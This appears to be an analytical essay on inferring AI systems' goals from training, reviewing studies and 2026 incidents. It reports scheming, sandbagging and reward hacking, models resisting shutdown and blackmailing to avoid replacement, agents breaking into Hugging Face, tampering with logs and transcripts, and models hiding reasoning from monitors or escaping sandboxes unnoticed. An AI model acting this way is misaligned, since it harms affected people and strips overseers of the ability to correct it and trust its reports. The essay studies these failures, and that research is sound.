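If the rival goals lead to exactly the same behaviour in training as the intended ones, the rewards are the same too. The odds then stay at 1 to 99 after any number of rounds, unless an inductive bias changes them.

Real rivals would probably include both kinds. Suppose that 9 of the 99 parts belong to rivals that behave just like the intended goals, and the other 90 belong to rivals that become less likely as in the table. After three rounds, the odds are 1,000 to 9,090, a probability of 9.9% for the intended goals. More rounds cannot raise it above 10%, because the intended goals started at odds of 1 to 9 against the rivals that behave in the same way. An observer who started with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the intended goals over those rivals would end up near 90% after watching the same training. The two observers would need evidence about inductive bias, or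 a test in which the two groups behave differently, to settle their disagreement.

### Developers' tests as selection

Developers also select when they test a system and decide whether to release or retrain it. Mallen and Shlegeris discuss "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a system high reward for doing something harmful. A system that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it knows the developers will then try to change it. A system that cares about its influence after release should refuse, and so should a schemer.

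For example, suppose that of 100 systems, 50 have the intended goals, 45 seek reward and 5 are schemers. A test catches 90% of the reward-seekers but no schemers, and it never flags a system with the intended goals. If the developers discard every system that fails, about 60 remain: 50 with the intended goals, 4.5 reward-seekers on average, and 5 schemers. The share of systems with unwanted goals falls from 50% to 16%, but the share of schemers rises from 5% to 8.4%. The test was worth doing, though schemers now make up just over half of the remaining systems with unwanted goals.

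Training a system until it passes can be worse than discarding it. *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up from the same group, Redwood Research, warns that a reward-seeker may only learn to distrust the test, or that training may replace its desire for reward with a desire for influence, which is harder to detect. If training keeps producing systems that fail, the developers have to choose between releasing one anyway, training against the test, and falling behind their competitors.

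The model represents training as a single process with a fixed graph, but the order of events can matter. If developers penalise a trick early in training, a system may never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward. The model also works best for systems that understand their situation, since a schemer that cannot tell a test from a real opportunity might reveal itself and lose its influence.

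In 2026 Mallen pointed out a larger omission. The model leaves out an AI system's reflection on its own motives, and that reflection might be the main influence on them. Motives could also spread between copies of a system that share memories or communicate, much as human culture spreads. Even an observer who had followed every reward in training could not predict these changes from the graph.

### Predictions about unseen organisms

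Biologists sometimes predict what an organism is like before anyone has seen it. In 1862 Charles Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar that kept its nectar at the bottom of a tube nearly a foot long. He predicted that the island had a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar, because a moth with a short tongue could not feed from the flower. Entomologists described such a moth in 1903.

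Such predictions are more reliable about an organism's behaviour than about its goals. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where nearly all the black dots are flies, a frog with either aim catches the same number of flies, so selection cannot favour either aim. Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that a frog has no such precise aim, and that evolution and training only have to produce suitable behaviour in the situations an organism or system is likely to meet. An observer can therefore predict what a frog will do in its usual pond, but would need to know how it recognises food to predict what it would do if someone scattered black beads over the pond.

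Carlsmith imagines human technology staying as it is while people continue to evolve for a vastly longer time. The people who came to dominate might want to spread their genes, or something closely related, such as many children. They might also have quite different long-term aims, and spread their genes to gain the power to pursue them. All three kinds of people could have equally large families, so we cannot tell which to expect just by knowing what selection rewards.

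Carlsmith notes several differences between evolution and AI training. Evolution selects genes, which build brains that then learn values, partly from other people, whereas training adjusts the network itself. Evolution also has to build an organism in small steps, which may be why animals don't have wheels, although wheels might be of little use in most habitats. If training behaves like random sampling, as Mingard and colleagues' results suggest, the order of the steps matters less, and an observer can't assume that training can't produce a design just because evolution never did. But Carlsmith guesses that the order does matter in training.

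Unlike nature, developers can add the equivalent of black beads to the training data and repeat the training to see whether it gives the same result. But an AI system may recognise a test and behave accordingly, whereas Darwin's moth could not learn what he expected and grow a longer tongue to match.

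## Experiments and incidents with current AI systems

Language models allow a more direct test of forecasts about training than moths do, because researchers can train the same model twice and change only one thing.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a request for code with insecure code and did not mention the security flaw. They then asked the model about other things, such as its views on humans and AI. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned. For example, it sometimes wrote that AI should enslave people. The original model never gave such answers. On a broader set of questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

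According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. It did not appear when the code in the examples was secure, or when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for an educational purpose, such as teaching a class. The code in the educational examples was just as insecure, so the flaws alone cannot explain the effect. It seems to have mattered that the assistant was harming someone who trusted it.

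Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and those researchers rated the actual results very surprising. A uniform prior would not have helped, since it gives no reason to expect that training on 6,000 pieces of code would change what a model writes about humans. An observer who assumed the worst might have refused to use the model, but would also have refused the one trained on the educational examples. An observer who looked only at what the training rewarded would have predicted insecure code and nothing else.

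Inductive bias is one possible explanation for the result. Human writing describes many people who harm others in more than one way, and making the assistant generally resemble such a person may be a smaller change to the network than making it sabotage code but otherwise behave well. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. Either explanation would be more convincing if someone had used it to predict the result beforehand.

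Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the user's message contained a trigger phrase. This model gave misaligned answers to other questions when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise, so someone who did not know the phrase could have tested it at length and found practically nothing wrong.

Reward hacking occurs in ordinary training, whereas few developers would deliberately train a model on sabotaged code. A model reward hacks when it earns reward through a trick instead of doing the task, such as making a test program stop early and report success. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model documents describing such tricks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks where the tricks worked.

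As the model learned to use the tricks, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the code 12% of the time. Nobody had rewarded either behaviour. After further safety training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

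In another version, the training instructions described taking shortcuts as acceptable. The model still used the tricks nearly every time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The same actions earned the same rewards in both versions, so a graph of the causes of reward, like the one in the behavioural selection model, would not by itself distinguish them. To predict the model's behaviour in other settings, an observer also had to know how the instructions described the tricks.

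### Tests for instrumental goals

Yufei He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, tested whether language models pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, gives a model a task along with opportunities to do things like copy itself or avoid being shut down. As they expected, models such as OpenAI's o1, which learned by reinforcement learning to get results, pursued instrumental goals more often on average than models trained mainly on people's ratings of their answers. In one case, a model with the task of making money tried to copy itself.

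*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) used the same benchmark to study the effect of adding a short instruction to each prompt. The open model Qwen3-30B pursued instrumental goals in about 82% of cases when the instruction encouraged them and in about 3% when it discouraged them.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, found a similar difference. They gave OpenAI's o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers also told it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100.

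These results look more like the behaviour of a model that has learned to finish tasks and follow instructions than that of an agent with randomly chosen goals. Such a model would resist shutdown mainly when nobody had told it not to, which is closer to what happened. An agent that resisted because it needed to survive to achieve its goals would still have that reason after a user told it to allow shutdown, although it might pretend to comply. However, o3 ignored an explicit instruction in seven runs.

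The prompt is the kind of adjustable setting that Turner and Tadepalli's theorem requires, and changing it raised the rate from 3% to 82%. But the theorem counts settings, and users write prompts for a purpose rather than picking them at random. The benchmark also tests models in situations chosen to make instrumental goals useful, so neither figure estimates how often a model pursues such goals in ordinary use.

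The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models continue sabotage that is already under way. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos Preview did so about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to share the tendency. An observer who only counted possible goals or assumed the worst would reach the same conclusion about all three, and so needs evidence about each model to tell them apart. AISI notes that it tested a limited number of scenarios and that the models may have recognised the tests.

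### Consistent and random errors

A model that misbehaves might not be aiming at anything. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues (2026) tested a 2023 theory by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour becomes more incoherent and harder to describe with a single goal.

Their measure splits a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

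Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the random part. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose we ask a model the same question many times and score each answer as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the model is wrong with probability p, the average squared error is p, which is the sum of the squared bias, p², and the variance, p(1 − p). The error-incoherence is therefore 1 − p.

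| How often the model is wrong | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| One time in ten | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The researchers applied versions of this measure to science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. In every case, the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more of its error was random, even after they controlled for task difficulty.

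On easy questions, larger models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller models, but on the hardest questions they were at least as random. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. Larger networks had less of both kinds of error, but consistent error fell faster with size, so the remaining error was increasingly random. They conclude that failures of future AI systems may more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

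If a model's errors are random, assuming the worst would often overstate the danger, because random errors aren't aimed at causing the most harm. They are also easier to correct than consistent ones. If a model is wrong one time in ten and the errors are independent, a majority vote of three attempts is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Voting doesn't help if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

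One objection is that incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while behaviour becomes more reliable. If a small model has a bias² of 8 and a variance of 2, and a larger one has a bias² of 0.4 and a variance of 0.6, incoherence rises from 20% to 60% even though the larger model has less of both kinds of error.

A high incoherence score also does not rule out a hidden aim. An agent that sabotages one task in a hundred, choosing at random so that nobody notices a pattern, has an incoherence of 99% by the formula above. Many of the questions also measure ability more than motive. If a student gets a hard sum wrong in a different way each time, we learn that they cannot do it, but not what they want. The airport driver from earlier could take a different route every day and still be pursuing one goal, so the measure is evidence about goals only if it scores the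 results an agent might care about.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. An observer can read it for signs of a motive that the answer alone would not reveal. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that, for most practical purposes, a chain of thought does not have to be a faithful record of how the model reached its answer, as long as readers can use it to identify things they care about, such as whether the model is about to cause harm.

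*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes how Google accidentally made a model's written reasoning less useful as evidence. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to that reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have greatly overestimated how well the training had worked.

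Suppose a model takes a shortcut on half of its tasks and leaves 11.2% of these shortcuts out of its reasoning. If its reasoning on a task mentions no shortcut, the probability that it took one is 0.056 / (0.056 + 0.5), or about 10%. If it leaves out 36.4%, the probability is about 27%. In both cases the observer sees reasoning that mentions no shortcut, and has to know how the model was trained to judge how likely it is that the model took one.

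Selection explains this well, because the penalty applied to mentions of shortcuts as well as to shortcuts themselves, so training favoured any pattern that avoided mentioning them. OpenAI researchers had produced the same effect deliberately in 2025, when they penalised a model for writing about cheating and it kept cheating but wrote about it less. An observer following a worst-case rule would also have distrusted the reasoning, but would have distrusted it just as much before the accident, when the text was more informative.

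Training on a model's reasoning need not teach it to hide cheating. A commenter in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argues that the risk is greatest when developers penalise mentions of cheating and also reward the model for finishing the task, because hidden cheating then gets the most reward. A separate training stage that rewarded only clear writing would not create this incentive.

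### What OpenAI's agents were after

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

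The first explanation, which came from OpenAI, was that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then sent two staff members to OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The three investigators worked there for six days and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the benchmark scored them.

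*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. This order of events suggests that the agents wanted more than the answers, since otherwise they would have had little reason to go on.

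The agents' own reasoning also supports this. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the agents did "extensive research" on how to alter or delete their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, but the belief had some basis. Readers of the METR report pointed out that ExploitGym's published code does penalise answers found by an unintended route. About 30% to 40% of its target programs may be impossible to break in the intended way, so an agent that kept to the rules could expect to fail many of the tasks.

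A rough calculation shows how much an investigator can infer from the order of events. Suppose that, before considering that order, the investigator thinks there is a 45% chance that the agent wants the answers, a 45% chance that it wants to satisfy the scorer, and a 10% chance that it wants power in the long run and needs good scores to get it. Suppose the investigator also thinks an agent that wants the answers has a 5% chance of continuing for days after it has them, while the other two kinds have an 80% chance.

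| Motive | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the answers | 45% | 5% |
| Satisfying the scorer | 45% | 78% |
| Long-term power | 10% | 17% |

The evidence counts strongly against the first motive but doesn't distinguish between the other two, since either would lead to the same persistence. Agents with long-term plans would have had good reason to evade detection by humans, but METR found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to do so. This makes long-term power a less likely motive, as long as the transcripts are reliable.

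There are reasons to be cautious about the investigation's findings. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models, one of which had played a minor part in the incident. In one case the analysis failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators found no sign that the GPT-5.6 models had lied to them.

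The investigators could not question the main research model involved. One reader of the report puts its share of the activity at 95%. Without access to this model, they could not run the best test of their conclusion, which was to put the same model in the same position, tell it truthfully that only the answer counted, and see whether it stopped. They also had to keep to a list of questions that did not include how the behaviour had arisen, and OpenAI could redact the report. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the text points out.

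The agents also did not all behave alike. One recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another had taken a leading part but vetoed a plan to deceive people. The finding about motive is therefore an average over many agents. It is fairly reliable about what most of them were working towards that week, but much less reliable about what they would have done if nobody had been scoring them.

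Under the behavioural selection model, these agents would count as fitness-seekers, and someone who knew the record of similar systems could have expected something like this. METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025) had already found models cheating on its tests even though they knew users did not want them to. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. Nobody seems to have predicted how well the agents would cooperate. The attack is also evidence against a simple reading of the "hot mess" theory, since hundreds of agents worked on a single project for days, though one incident cannot refute a result about averages.

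An observer who had assumed the worst might have stopped the attack, despite being wrong about the motive. OpenAI said the monitoring it used by the time of its report would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That monitoring checks the agents' written reasoning, so it depends on the agents continuing to write down what they are doing.

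### When the model suspects a test

A month after the Hugging Face attack, AISI published a report on an incident in its own testing. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and the model had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

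*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. If it had sincerely believed this, its actions would be weak evidence of how it treats real people. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This suggests that the reasoning was at least partly an excuse. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real.

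Good behaviour in a suspected test is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these experiments, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or a greater awareness of being tested. Both explanations predict the same test results but different behaviour outside tests.

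AISI examined the problem again in December 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in one pre-release test, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI has found that its agents write down much less of their reasoning when they know a monitor is watching.

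A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently because of it, but an earlier experiment suggests how large the difference can be. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. It did so in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. The researchers did not control which of these the model believed, so something else may have influenced both the belief and the behaviour.

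Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.5% of cases when it suspects a test and 4% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation cases, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be about 0.6%. If it suspects one in only 10% of real use, the rate there will be about 3.7%, nearly six times as high. If suspicion did not change the model's behaviour, how often it suspects a test would not matter, so the observer needs to know how large that change is.

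cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic has not published this for Mythos 5.2. The company did publish a related figure. In 43% of its automated audits, a second model judged that Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But the score does not reveal whether the choice became better or worse, or by how much.

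Models' awareness of being tested has already limited what outsiders are willing to conclude about them. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* recounts that Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found so much of this awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that the group did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. As with Bostrom's treacherous turn, good behavior in tests would have been weak evidence of how the model behaves outside them.

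Monitoring models in real use avoids part of this problem, but it is becoming harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a system. In AISI's tests without written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the previous best result was on problems that would take about six. A model that can do this much without writing has less need to reveal a plan in its written reasoning.

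AISI also instructed models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. These figures measure what models can do on request, not how often they would try without being asked. Even so, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had expected.

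### Reading a model's internal activity

A model may leave its suspicions out of its written reasoning, so an observer can try to find them in its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it works. Developers can record all of these numbers, but a person cannot tell what they mean just by reading them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation into a description in ordinary language, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed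 it was being evaluated but did not write this down.

The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a description could help the second copy reconstruct the numbers and still mislead a person. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods. They also tested the technique on a deliberately misaligned model, for which they knew the right answer. AI agents that used the technique investigated the model more successfully than agents that did not.

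*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, now concentrates on tools that translate a model's internal activity into language. For years the team mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into components that people can interpret, but this has proved difficult. Meanwhile, Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its text reveals less. Translating internal activity into language has gone better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

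Reading the main model's activations might have helped at OpenAI, because it could have given the investigators evidence of motive that the agents had not written themselves. Henry searched METR's 91 pages and OpenAI's 51 and found no mention of activations or interpretability. Such a reading might not have settled the matter, since Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with long chains of reasoning and agents in complex environments, and the incident involved both.

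The kind of accident that Google had with written reasoning could also happen with internal readings. If developers penalised a model whenever a reading showed that it suspected a test, training could favour any change that stopped the reading from showing suspicion, including one that only moved the suspicion to where the tool could not detect it. An observer who relies on such a reading would therefore want to know whether anyone had trained the model against it.
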